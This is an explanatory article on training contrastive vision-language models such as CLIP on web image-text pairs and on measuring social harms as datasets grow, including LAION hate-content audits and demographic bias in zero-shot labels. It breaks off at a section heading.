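# Measuring social harms when the training data of vision-language models is scaled up

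## How image-text models are trained and scored, and what counts as a social harm

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images paired with text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is a contrastive model, which means that given a picture and a sentence, it returns a number for how well the two match. That number is enough to classify and search photographs. Developers also build CLIP into object detectors, captioning systems and image generators, so a fault in CLIP can turn up in a lot of other software.

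CLIP was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. Later datasets have grown into the billions because larger ones have tended to produce more accurate models, and dataset builders mostly report accuracy. Researchers need different measurements to tell whether a larger dataset makes a model attach the word "criminal" to more faces or do worse on photographs from some parts of the world.

### Pairs from the web

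The text paired with each image is alt-text rather than a caption written for training. Alt-text is the words in a web page's code that stand in for an image when a browser cannot load it or when a blind visitor uses a screen reader. Its quality is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had useless words like "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to rank higher in search results. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) prints samples from the 1.8 billion pairs that Google researchers gathered for ALIGN, a model much like CLIP. They range from "motorcycle front wheel" to "thumbnail for version as of 21".

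OpenAI never released its own dataset. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Most outside replications use public datasets from LAION, a non-profit.

LAION starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the first large dataset, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, extracted the image tags that had alt-text and removed duplicates, texts under five characters and images under 5 kilobytes. They then used an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

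*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method as LAION-400M to more of the web. The similarity step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs, leaving 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and form the subset called LAION-2B-en. Much of the argument about scale and harm is based on comparing this subset with LAION-400M.

The larger dataset, LAION-2B-en, also used a lower threshold of 0.28, so it includes pairs that match a little less well. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) checked whether this matters by training one model on LAION-400M and another on a random 400 million pairs from the larger set. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but a harm metric could still differ between the two models.

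### The contrastive loss

The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a long list of numbers called a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's vector is more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

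It does so batch by batch. Take $N$ pairs. For each image, the model must pick out its own caption from all $N$ captions in the batch, and for each caption it must pick out its own image. The loss is the average penalty for getting this wrong. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, give it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot e_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot e_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot e_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_j\cdot e_i/\tau)}\right]$$

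Here $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $e_i$ is the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one, so their dot product is the cosine similarity. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for the image, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for the caption. The model also learns the temperature $\tau$; the smaller it is, the more small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. A model that scored every combination alike would have a loss of $\log N$, about 9.7 for ALIGN's batches of 16,384 pairs, and a model that always put nearly all its probability on the right match would have a loss near zero.

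Nothing in the formula refers to truth or fairness. The right answer for an image is whatever text sat beside it on the web page. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, spell out what a model that minimises this loss ends up estimating:

$$\frac{p(t\mid i)}{p(t)} = \frac{\exp(a\, v_t\cdot v_i)}{Z(i)}$$

The left side is the probability of text $t$ given image $i$, divided by the overall probability of that text. On the right, $v_t$ and $v_i$ are the text and image vectors, $a$ is a scaling factor (the inverse of the temperature) and $Z(i)$ is a constant for each image. So the similarity score tracks the logarithm of how much more often a text and an image occur together than they would by chance. The same relation holds with image and text swapped.

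The loss therefore rewards stereotypes. Suppose captions with the word "nurse" accompany pictures of women far more often than the overall share of women would predict. The loss then falls if the model scores "nurse" higher for a woman at a desk than for a man at the same desk, whatever their jobs. With the scaling factor near 100, as in trained CLIP models, a doubling of the ratio corresponds to a difference of only 0.007 in cosine similarity. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that training includes no demographic labels, so anything the model learns about race or gender must come from the text.

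The equation describes an ideal model, which real models only approximate. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely real models follow their training data. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people shown in LAION-400M. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women. They then compared how similar a CLIP model trained on the same data rated each word to pictures of women and to pictures of men. A linear fit based on how often the training images showed women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this comparison, depending on the test pictures. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

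Girrbach and colleagues write that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is the share of the variation in bias between words. Co-occurrence therefore helps predict which words lean male or female in the model, but rebalancing the captions would not necessarily remove 60–70% of the bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not white.

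### Scores, scaling laws and checkpoints

Once trained, a contrastive model can sort images into categories it never had as a training task. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes the labels as text, say "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf", and the model compares the image with each. Suppose the cosine similarities are 0.25 and 0.23. They look nearly equal, but the model multiplies them by its scaling factor of about 100, giving 25 and 23, and then applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each number and divides by the total:

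$$\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{23}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

So "dog" gets about 88 per cent and "wolf" about 12.

These percentages only make sense relative to the list of labels. They always add up to 100, and "none of these" is a possible result only if the user includes it as a label. Adding a third label with a similarity of 0.26 lowers "dog" from 88% to about 26% for the same picture and model. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an early study from OpenAI, found the same effect with photographs of faces. When the list included crime-related words and animal names, CLIP assigned one of them to 35.0% of the photographs of children aged three to nine. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%.

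The usual headline score is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It is the share of photographs for which the model's top label is correct. CLIP reached 76.2%, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier zero-shot result. The other common test is retrieval, in which the model ranks a pool of captions for each image, or a pool of images for each caption. Recall at 1 is the share of cases in which the paired item ranks first, and recall at 5 is the share in which it ranks in the top five. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, ALIGN ranked a correct caption first for 58.6% of images and the correct image first for 45.6% of captions.

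A scaling law describes how such scores change as training grows. Cherti and colleagues fitted the form

$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ the total computation spent on training, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. For ImageNet error in models trained on LAION data they found $\alpha = -0.11$, which means that ten times the computation multiplies the error by about 0.78. OpenAI's own CLIP models improved faster, with $\alpha = -0.16$. A data scaling law has the same form with the number of training pairs in place of $C$. Its attraction is that a few small training runs allow a forecast for a large one.

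Researchers measure what the data contributes with a scaling ablation, in which they change the amount of training data, hold the rest as fixed as possible, and compare scores. Cherti and colleagues did this with 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion pairs. However, if the total number of training samples is fixed, each pair in a larger dataset is repeated less often. In a run of 13 billion samples, a model is trained on each pair in LAION-400M about 32 times and each pair in LAION-2B-en fewer than 6 times. At that length, and at a shorter one of 3 billion samples, the scores of the two smaller model designs stayed level or got worse when the dataset grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion. The larger dataset gave clearly better scores only at 34 billion samples. Comparing harm between two such models has the same problem, since a difference could come from the data or from how thoroughly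 each model has learned it.

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training or at its end. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can't substitute for one from the end of a shorter run, because the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, falls during training on a schedule that depends on the planned length. Cherti and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each length.

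### What counts as harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five categories, from demeaning portrayals of groups to damage to society at large. For image-text models, four more specific kinds of harm come up often.

One social harm is labelling people in demeaning or stereotyped ways. Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP gave an animal label to about 14% of the images of Black people and to under 8% of the images of every other group. It also applied milder stereotypes unevenly by gender. For photographs of members of the US Congress, its low-probability labels included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for the women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for the men.

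Another social harm is worse service, which *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines as a system underperforming for people because of social characteristics such as ethnicity or gender identity. Disability is also such a characteristic. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP and found accuracy 15 percentage points lower on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on ordinary web images. Accuracy was especially low for objects such as guide canes. Larger training sets raised accuracy on both these objects and everyday ones, but the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

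Training data can also contain hateful or sexual content. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) reproduce alt-texts from LAION, including a pornographic caption about the beating of a bound woman. LAION's own detector flagged 3% of the images in LAION-5B as unsafe for viewing at work. LAION tagged these images but left them in, and advised against using the dataset for deployed systems without careful study. According to Hong and colleagues, an audit also identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led to the dataset's takedown in December 2023.

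The last kind of harm is easy to overlook because it concerns cultures and regions that hardly appear in the data. Similarity filtering can make this worse, since the filter is a CLIP model and gives low scores to whatever CLIP learned poorly. Hong and colleagues examined a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, from which the standard filter keeps the best-matching 30%. The filter kept data related to Western countries more often than data related to other countries, and it dropped data about LGBTQ+ people at higher rates. Some groups that were already scarce in the pool lost the largest share of their data.

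These examples mix harms that arise at different stages. A caption that calls an ordinary man a thug is a harm in the data. If a model trained on many such captions ranks "criminal" first for the faces of similar men, that is a harm in the model's output. A person is harmed later if a shop runs the model on its camera footage and a guard stops someone as a result. Shelby and colleagues use "harm" only for this final stage, defining harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world".

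Evidence is needed to show that a problem at one stage leads to a problem at another. A hateful caption may have no detectable effect on the model, and a stereotyped score harms nobody until the model is used. But images of child abuse harm the children in them even when no model is involved. Unfair allocation of jobs, loans or information, which the *Playbook* lists as a separate harm, depends mostly on how an institution uses a model's output, so a test on a checkpoint can at best indicate a risk of it.

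Harm in a model's output can be measured as a harm rate, the share of all images given a bad label, or as a disparity between groups. Al Sahili and colleagues give the example of a model that labels 12% of portraits of Black men and 8% of portraits of White men "criminal". The relative disparity is 50%, and the harm rate is 10% if the groups are equal in size. If a new model lowers the figures to 2% and 1%, the harm rate falls to 1.5% but the relative disparity doubles to 100%, so whether the new model is "less harmful" depends on the measure used.

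Researchers disagree about the effects of making datasets larger. Jia and colleagues argued that the scale of a web dataset can make up for its noise, citing accuracy in classification and retrieval as evidence. Birhane and colleagues reject the idea that bad captions average out, and report that both hateful text and racial stereotyping increased between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en.

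## What the papers on scaling data measured, and why those scores miss harms

The argument that scale makes up for noise rests on a fairly small experiment. Jia and colleagues drew random samples of 3, 6 and 12 million pairs from ALIGN's web data and trained the same model design on each sample and on Conceptual Captions, a cleaned set of about 3 million pairs. They tested the models on MS-COCO retrieval. They also used the image encoder alone to match each ImageNet test photograph to the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, then checked whether the two had the same label.

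| Training data | Right caption ranked first (%) | Right image ranked first (%) | Nearest ImageNet photograph has the same label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |

At equal size, the cleaned data did far better than the noisy data, but a noisy set four times as large did better than the cleaned set on every score. Since web pairs are cheap to collect, a developer who cares only about these scores has little reason to pay for cleaning.

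### The scaling experiments

Jia and colleagues also compared models trained on ALIGN's full dataset with models trained on a random tenth of it. A large model ranked the right caption first for 55.4% of images when trained on the full dataset, up from 52.0% with a tenth of the data. A small model gained less than one percentage point on any score from the full dataset.

They used only these two tests because the results tracked the other scores in their paper, but those other scores also measured classification and retrieval. A closing section lists several possible harms: harmful alt-text could reinforce the attitudes behind it, stereotypes could carry over from the web, and the model could work less well on some cultures' clothing, food and art. They do not measure these harms, but they recommend further analysis before anyone uses the model in practice.

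The next big step was BASIC, another Google model. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) expanded ALIGN's dataset from 1.7 billion pairs to 6.6 billion. This raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 points for the small BASIC model and 5.8 points for the medium one. Moving from the small model to the medium one raised accuracy more, by 11.7 points.

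The 5 billion extra pairs came from JFT, an internal Google collection whose images carry labels from a list of about 29,000 classes instead of web captions. Pham and colleagues joined each image's labels with "and" to make a caption. ImageNet accuracy also depends on picking the right class name, so some of the gain may come from the kind of text they added. BASIC is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding more alt-text. Class names presumably contain fewer slurs than alt-text, so hateful associations could even have weakened as the dataset grew. Outsiders can't check this because Google released neither the model nor the data.

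For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues scored models on ImageNet, on variants of ImageNet with different kinds of images, and on a collection of 35 classification tasks. The detector scores they published for unsafe and toxic content help users filter the dataset but don't measure what a model learned from it.

Cherti and colleagues also measured classification and retrieval in their study of OpenCLIP scaling laws. Some of their models differ only in training data, which makes the effect of dataset size easier to isolate. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) lists two such models, each trained on 13 billion samples. The one trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8% on ImageNet, and the one trained on LAION-2B-en, which has nearly six times as many pairs, reached 73.1%. Birhane and colleagues quote a larger gain from the LAION-5B paper, from 73.9% to 75.4%, but the second model in that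 comparison also trained on about two and a half times as many samples.

DataComp is a competition in building datasets. The organisers supply a pool of image-text pairs from the web, and entrants decide which to keep. The competition has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale the organisers fix the training code and the number of training samples, so that differences in score come from the data. Every model is scored on the same 38 tests, 35 of which are classification tasks.

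Gadre and colleagues ran more than three hundred baseline experiments, and those with random subsets come closest to a pure test of size. At the second-largest scale, a model trained once on each of 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs reached 45.9% on ImageNet. A model trained ten times on a random tenth of those pairs reached 42.6%, but its average over all 38 tests was slightly higher, at 44.2% against 43.7%. The choice of pairs mattered much more than their number. At the largest scale, a model trained on 1.4 billion selected pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet, while one trained on the whole pool of 12.8 billion reached 72.3%.

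Three of the 38 DataComp tests relate to fairness. They use worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it does worst on. Dollar Street has photographs of household items from homes around the world, grouped by income. GeoDE has photographs of everyday objects, with equal numbers from each of six world regions. FMoW has satellite images grouped by region. These are harm metrics in the sense used here, and every DataComp model gets a score on them.

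| Work | Dataset sizes compared | Scores used in the comparison | Harm metrics | Inside the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (ALIGN) | 3, 6 and 12 million noisy pairs, 3 million cleaned pairs; a tenth and all of the full dataset | MS-COCO retrieval, ImageNet nearest neighbour | None | – |
| Pham and colleagues (BASIC) | 1.7 and 6.6 billion | ImageNet accuracy | None | – |
| Schuhmann and colleagues (LAION-5B) | 400 million and 2.32 billion | ImageNet and variants, 35 classification tasks | Detector scores for unsafe and toxic content | No, they describe the dataset |
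| Cherti and colleagues (OpenCLIP) | 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion | Classification and retrieval | None | – |
| Gadre and colleagues (DataComp) | Subsets of pools from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion | 38 classification and retrieval tests | Worst-group accuracy on three tests; labels given to faces | Worst-group accuracy yes, faces no |

### Harm checks outside the scaling experiments

OpenAI did check CLIP for bias when it published the model. In its FairFace test, CLIP gave animal labels to about 14% of the images of Black people. The available labels covered race and gender, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

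The precision of a rate depends on the number of test images, not on how many images the model trained on. That makes it irrelevant that the check's 10,000 images amount to 0.0025% of the size of CLIP's training set, which Birhane and colleagues point out when they call the check minimal. If FairFace's seven racial groups are equally large, each has about 1,400 photographs, and a rate of 14% has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. Dividing the sample by race, gender and nine age bands leaves only about 80 photographs in each group and raises that margin to nearly 8 points.

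A more serious limitation is that the check could not measure the effect of scaling up the data, because OpenAI trained every version of CLIP on the same dataset.

Gadre and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on FairFace and on UTKFace, another collection of labelled faces. They tested the best model from each of the competition's two tracks. The first model trained on the 1.4 billion selected pairs, in which software had blurred the faces it could detect. The second trained on a larger selection from the pool, plus 109 million pairs from four outside sources in which faces had not been blurred.

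Animal labels had almost disappeared. Gadre and colleagues write that at most 0.1% of any group received one, although their results include 0.2% for White faces in UTKFace. Blurred faces can't fully explain the drop, since the rate was just as low for the second model.

Other errors remained common. The first model labelled 20.7% of the Black men in FairFace as female, compared with 8.7% of the White men. Its rates for East Asian and Southeast Asian men were 19.3% and 17.0%. Crime-related labels were also frequent, and they differed sharply between the two models:

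| FairFace group | Crime-related label, first model (%) | Crime-related label, second model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino/Hispanic | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 8.6 | 30.9 |

Oddly, the first model gave White faces the most crime labels and Black faces the fewest. This may be because the other available labels combined race and gender, as in "black woman". Web captions probably mention that someone is Black more often than that someone is White, so "criminal" may outscore "white man" more easily than it outscores "black man".

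These two models had similar accuracy on ImageNet (79.2% and 77.6%), yet the second was more than four times as likely to give a Black or Southeast Asian face a crime label. The reason is unclear because the training sets differ in their filtering, outside sources and blurring of faces. Gadre and colleagues ran the face tests on only two of several hundred models, so their results cannot show a trend with dataset size.

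Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) object to this practice in *Into the LAION's Den*. Under the heading "appropriate and consistent metrics", they review the ablations for ALIGN, BASIC and LAION-5B and write that harm metrics are "rarely incorporated as part of the model check-pointing process". Developers may discuss bias in an ethics section, but they use other metrics to judge whether a larger dataset is an improvement. Many of these datasets are used to build search systems and image generators for the general public, and the usual metrics hardly reflect how diverse that public is.

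Birhane and colleagues wrote "never" in their earlier paper on hate scaling laws and now write "rarely", which is more accurate. DataComp includes worst-group accuracy, and Google researchers who later trained models on up to 100 billion pairs reported fairness scores at each size. But DataComp's worst-group tests cover household objects and satellite images, and none of the five comparisons in the table of papers above tracked how a model labels people as its dataset grows.

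The papers don't measure even accuracy consistently. ALIGN's ablation used nearest neighbours on ImageNet, BASIC's used zero-shot accuracy, and LAION-5B's added 35 other tasks. Birhane and colleagues conclude that users can't properly compare these datasets without rerunning the tests themselves. DataComp largely solves this problem for accuracy, because it trains models the same way on every dataset and runs the same 38 tests on them.

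### Why accuracy and retrieval miss harms

Zero-shot classification can only return labels from a given list, and ImageNet's labels are nearly all animals, plants and objects. Only three are kinds of people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. A model may match a face more closely to "criminal" than to "man", but ImageNet can't reveal this because neither word is one of its labels. DataComp's best model had the top ImageNet score in its competition, yet it classified a quarter of White faces as criminal, thieving or suspicious when those labels were available.

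ALIGN's nearest-neighbour test is even less informative because it doesn't involve text. Whether a model makes a harmful association between a face and a word depends on how the image encoder's output for the face compares with the text encoder's output for the word. Two models with the same image encoder would get the same score on this test, whatever their text encoders had learned.

A longer list of tests doesn't help much if few of them involve people. DataComp's 38 tests include ones on satellite images, traffic signs, flowers, pets, handwritten digits and slides of tumour tissue. Every model did little better than guessing on five of the tests, including counting objects and spotting cancer in tissue. Those five scores add noise to the average, and a developer can learn almost nothing about the data from them.

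Average scores can also hide a decline for a small group. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 photographs, 9,500 show things from a majority culture and 500 show things from a minority culture. The old model gets 75% of the majority's photographs right and 65% of the minority's. A new model, trained on more data, gets 78% and 50% right, so overall accuracy rises from 74.5% to 76.6%.

| | Majority (9,500) | Minority (500) | All (10,000) |
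|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7,125 right (75%) | 325 right (65%) | 7,450 right (74.5%) |
| New model | 7,410 right (78%) | 250 right (50%) | 7,660 right (76.6%) |

Average accuracy has risen by 2.1 points, which most scaling papers would call a success, while the minority's accuracy has fallen by 15. If the minority makes up a share $q$ of the test set, the change in the average is

$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{majority}} + q\,\Delta_{\text{minority}}$$

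With $q$ at 5%, a gain of one point for the majority cancels a loss of 19 points for the minority.

In DataComp's face tests, overall accuracy at recognising gender in FairFace rose from 91.7% for the first model to 93.9% for the second, but accuracy for Black women fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. Most of the overall improvement was in photographs of men, and the gains outweighed the loss for Black women in the overall score.

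An average over several tests can also hide a failure on one of them. Pham and colleagues compared their largest BASIC model with OpenAI's largest CLIP model on 17 classification tests. BASIC did better on 14 of them, and its plain average was 78.6% against CLIP's 77.9%. But its accuracy on handwritten digits was 40.3%, against CLIP's 88.3%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the relatively few images of handwritten digits in their training data. They noticed the failure because one of the tests was specifically on digits. Many groups of people are just as scarce in web data, and a model's failures on them go unnoticed if no test covers them.

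DataComp's fairness tests have a milder form of this problem. Each test makes up one thirty-eighth of the overall average, so a 10-point drop in accuracy for the poorest households in Dollar Street would lower that average by about 0.26 points, which an entrant could easily make up on other tests.

Scores also depend on where the test photographs come from. ImageNet draws far more on North America and Europe than on the rest of the world, and models trained on it do steadily better on Dollar Street as household income rises. Gadre and colleagues found a similar bias in their models, and those with higher average accuracy had a larger gap between the average and the worst-off group. The larger gap doesn't mean that poorer households got worse results in absolute terms, because a gap can widen while accuracy rises for everybody. On GeoDE, by contrast, accuracy improved steadily in all six regions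 as the scale of training increased, and the gaps between regions were smaller. This is evidence that scale can help people outside the West, at least with everyday objects.

Researchers have also begun to use ImageNet to select training data. To build their best dataset, Gadre and colleagues first dropped pairs without English captions and sorted the remaining images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures. They kept a cluster only if it was the closest match for at least one ImageNet photograph, and then dropped pairs with low CLIP scores. This method, which removes most images unlike those in ImageNet, unsurprisingly gave the highest ImageNet accuracy in the competition. If ImageNet lacks the cooking pots or wedding clothes of some region, the filter tends to remove them from the training data, and ImageNet accuracy can't measure the loss.

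Retrieval is flawed in a different way because it treats the paired caption as the truth. Suppose a test photograph shows a woman doctor in scrubs beside a hospital bed, but its caption reads "a nurse talks to a patient". A model gets the point for ranking this caption first and loses it for ranking "a doctor talks to a patient" first, even though that caption, which belongs to another photograph, is correct. Training on web captions also rewards guessing that a woman in scrubs is a nurse, so a model that has learned this stereotype can score higher than one that hasn't.

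Recall at 1 also measures only the top result, while someone who types "a doctor" into an image search sees a whole page. If the paired photograph comes first and the next twenty all show White men, the score is perfect. A wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount whether it is a harmless mix-up or a slur.

### The case for the usual scores

Developers still have good reasons to like accuracy and retrieval tests. A zero-shot test is inexpensive because it needs no further training, only a pass through the model for each image. The correct answers are also largely settled, so two laboratories that test the same model on ImageNet should get nearly the same score.

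The scores also follow scaling laws, and Gadre and colleagues found that results from small experiments predict those from larger ones fairly well. They ranked their filtering methods by ImageNet accuracy at different scales and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.90 between the smallest scale and the next, and 0.81 between the smallest and the second-largest. Discarding bad methods at the smallest scale saves a lot of money, because a run there takes 4 hours on one graphics processor, while a run at the largest scale takes 81 hours on 512 of them, or about 41,000 processor-hours.

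ImageNet accuracy is also a good proxy for general ability. Across DataComp's models, its correlation with the average score on all 38 tests was 0.99. Its correlation with the ability to answer questions about pictures, which was not among the 38, was 0.88. But DataComp also reports that the correlation with individual tests varied a lot and was sometimes negative. A high correlation with the average therefore doesn't show that a model with better ImageNet accuracy will do better on the only test that includes a particular group.

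The compute required is a poor reason for leaving out harm metrics. OpenAI's bias check on faces uses 10,000 photographs, a fifth as many as the standard ImageNet test, and needs only one pass through the model for each. A developer with enough compute to test every model on ImageNet can therefore run a face test on them too. Gadre and colleagues could have run their face tests on all of their baseline models with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train them.

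A better reason is that harm scores are hard to compare. Researchers broadly agree on which ImageNet photographs show a goldfish, but they have no agreed list of demeaning labels. Gadre and colleagues warn that race and gender are not fixed categories that one can read from a photograph. Birhane and colleagues concede that changing the labels, the sentence around them or the model design could easily reverse their results on crime labels. Developers can therefore fairly say that harm scores from different laboratories may not mean the same thing. But this matters much less within a single scaling experiment, where researchers can test every model on the same photographs and labels.

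## Audits of the training data

Researchers can also look for harm in a dataset itself, before anyone trains a model on it. Outside auditors have mostly studied the data from LAION and DataComp, because OpenAI and Google keep theirs private.

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an early audit of LAION-400M, came out within months of the dataset's release. The researchers typed ordinary words into the dataset's public search page, and "Asian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all brought up images from pornographic websites. The search page ran on CLIP, which could have caused these results, so they also searched the captions directly and checked whether each matching caption or the image's web address contained any of a short list of sexual terms. They found such terms for 34% of the captions with "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture),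 28% of those with "Latina" and 16% of those with "nun".

The word list was crude because it included "hot", which is also part of "photo" and "hotel". There is also no figure for a word like "man" for comparison. LAION's own detector marked only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs flagged by the list as unsafe, so either the detector missed many unsafe pairs or the list caught many harmless ones. An audit of one dataset also can't show whether a larger one is worse.

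### The Hate Content Rate

The later hate audit does compare two dataset sizes. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 random rows from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions. They ran each caption through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier for misogyny and racism. It gives three probabilities: that the text is hateful, that it has a specific target, and that it is aggressive.

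The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold $P$:

$$\text{HCR}(P) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i > P)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled captions, $p_i$ is the score of caption $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score can be any of the three probabilities or the highest of them. A caption about "illegal immigrants" benefiting from President Biden's spending scored 0.90 for hate. A plea to tell a man to burn his trousers scored 0.40 for hate and 0.52 for aggression, so with a threshold of 0.5 it counts if the highest score is used but not if the hate score is used.

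At that threshold, Birhane and colleagues found a rate of 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). The rate was also higher for the larger dataset at every other threshold. The paper gives these same two rates for hateful text alone and for text flagged on any of the three scores. They can hardly be right for both measures, because captions like the one about the trousers count only under the second.

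They describe the increase as "nearly 12%". This is the gap between the nearest ends of the two intervals:

$$\frac{0.341 - 0.304}{0.304} \approx 12\%, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \frac{0.344 - 0.298}{0.298} \approx 15\%$$

The second figure, calculated from the rates, is the better estimate. A standard confidence interval for the increase is about 13% to 18%, so the headline figure is slightly too low. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or one more flagged caption in every 2,200.

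Birhane and colleagues also compared the datasets file by file, and the average rates for hateful text were 2.64 standard deviations apart. This figure mostly reflects the size of the samples and doesn't measure how serious the increase is, though it would normally count as a huge effect. The files are random slices of each dataset, and nearly all the variation between them comes from sampling only 100,000 captions per file. With 10,000 captions per file, the same difference in rates would be about 0.8 standard deviations, and with a million it would be about 8.

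### Rate and count

Multiplying each rate by the size of its dataset gives the number of flagged captions.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | 414 million | 2.32 billion | 5.6 |
| Share of captions flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% | 1.15 |
| Captions flagged | 1.2 million | 8.0 million | 6.5 |
| Captions not flagged | 413 million | 2.31 billion | 5.6 |

The number of flagged captions rose by 6.7 million, which sounds alarming, while the share of captions that passed fell from 99.70% to 99.66%, which sounds like nothing. Most of the extra captions come simply from size. At the old rate the larger dataset would have had 6.9 million flagged captions, so the higher rate accounts for only about 1.1 million of the increase. (Birhane and colleagues put the total for LAION-2B-en at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but the upper end of their own interval works out at just over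 8 million.)

For training, the rate of flagged captions usually matters more than the count. A model trained on 13 billion samples is shown about 39 million flagged captions if the samples come from LAION-400M and about 45 million if they come from LAION-2B-en. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some experimental support. It found that the proportion of unsafe training images, rather than their number, determined how often image generators produced unsafe pictures. The count matters more for the people in the pictures, because they don't benefit from the harmless pairs in the rest of the dataset.

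### Other explanations for the increase

The larger dataset has a slightly higher rate, at least as measured by this classifier, but it is much less clear that its size is the reason. LAION also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues name as a possible cause. They also suspect that the scraper drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl as the dataset grew. That would be a drawback of scale itself, since anyone who wants more pairs eventually has to accept worse ones.

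LAION publishes a similarity score with every pair, so an auditor should be able to separate these explanations by recalculating the rate for only the LAION-2B-en pairs that score above 0.30. If the rate dropped back to 0.298%, the looser threshold would explain the whole increase.

Web pages are also not independent of each other. One site can supply a million captions written to the same template, and Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates. The confidence intervals still describe the two datasets, because the rows were sampled at random, but this dependence limits any claim about scaling in general. The higher rate amounts to about 1.1 million captions, which a few large pornographic sites could have supplied, and another crawl of the same size might have missed those sites. The audit compares only two datasets, which is too few to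 establish a general trend as datasets grow.

The result also depends on a single classifier, pysentimiento, which makes mistakes. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how it handles different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the audit with different tools.

### Why an image filter leaves hateful captions behind

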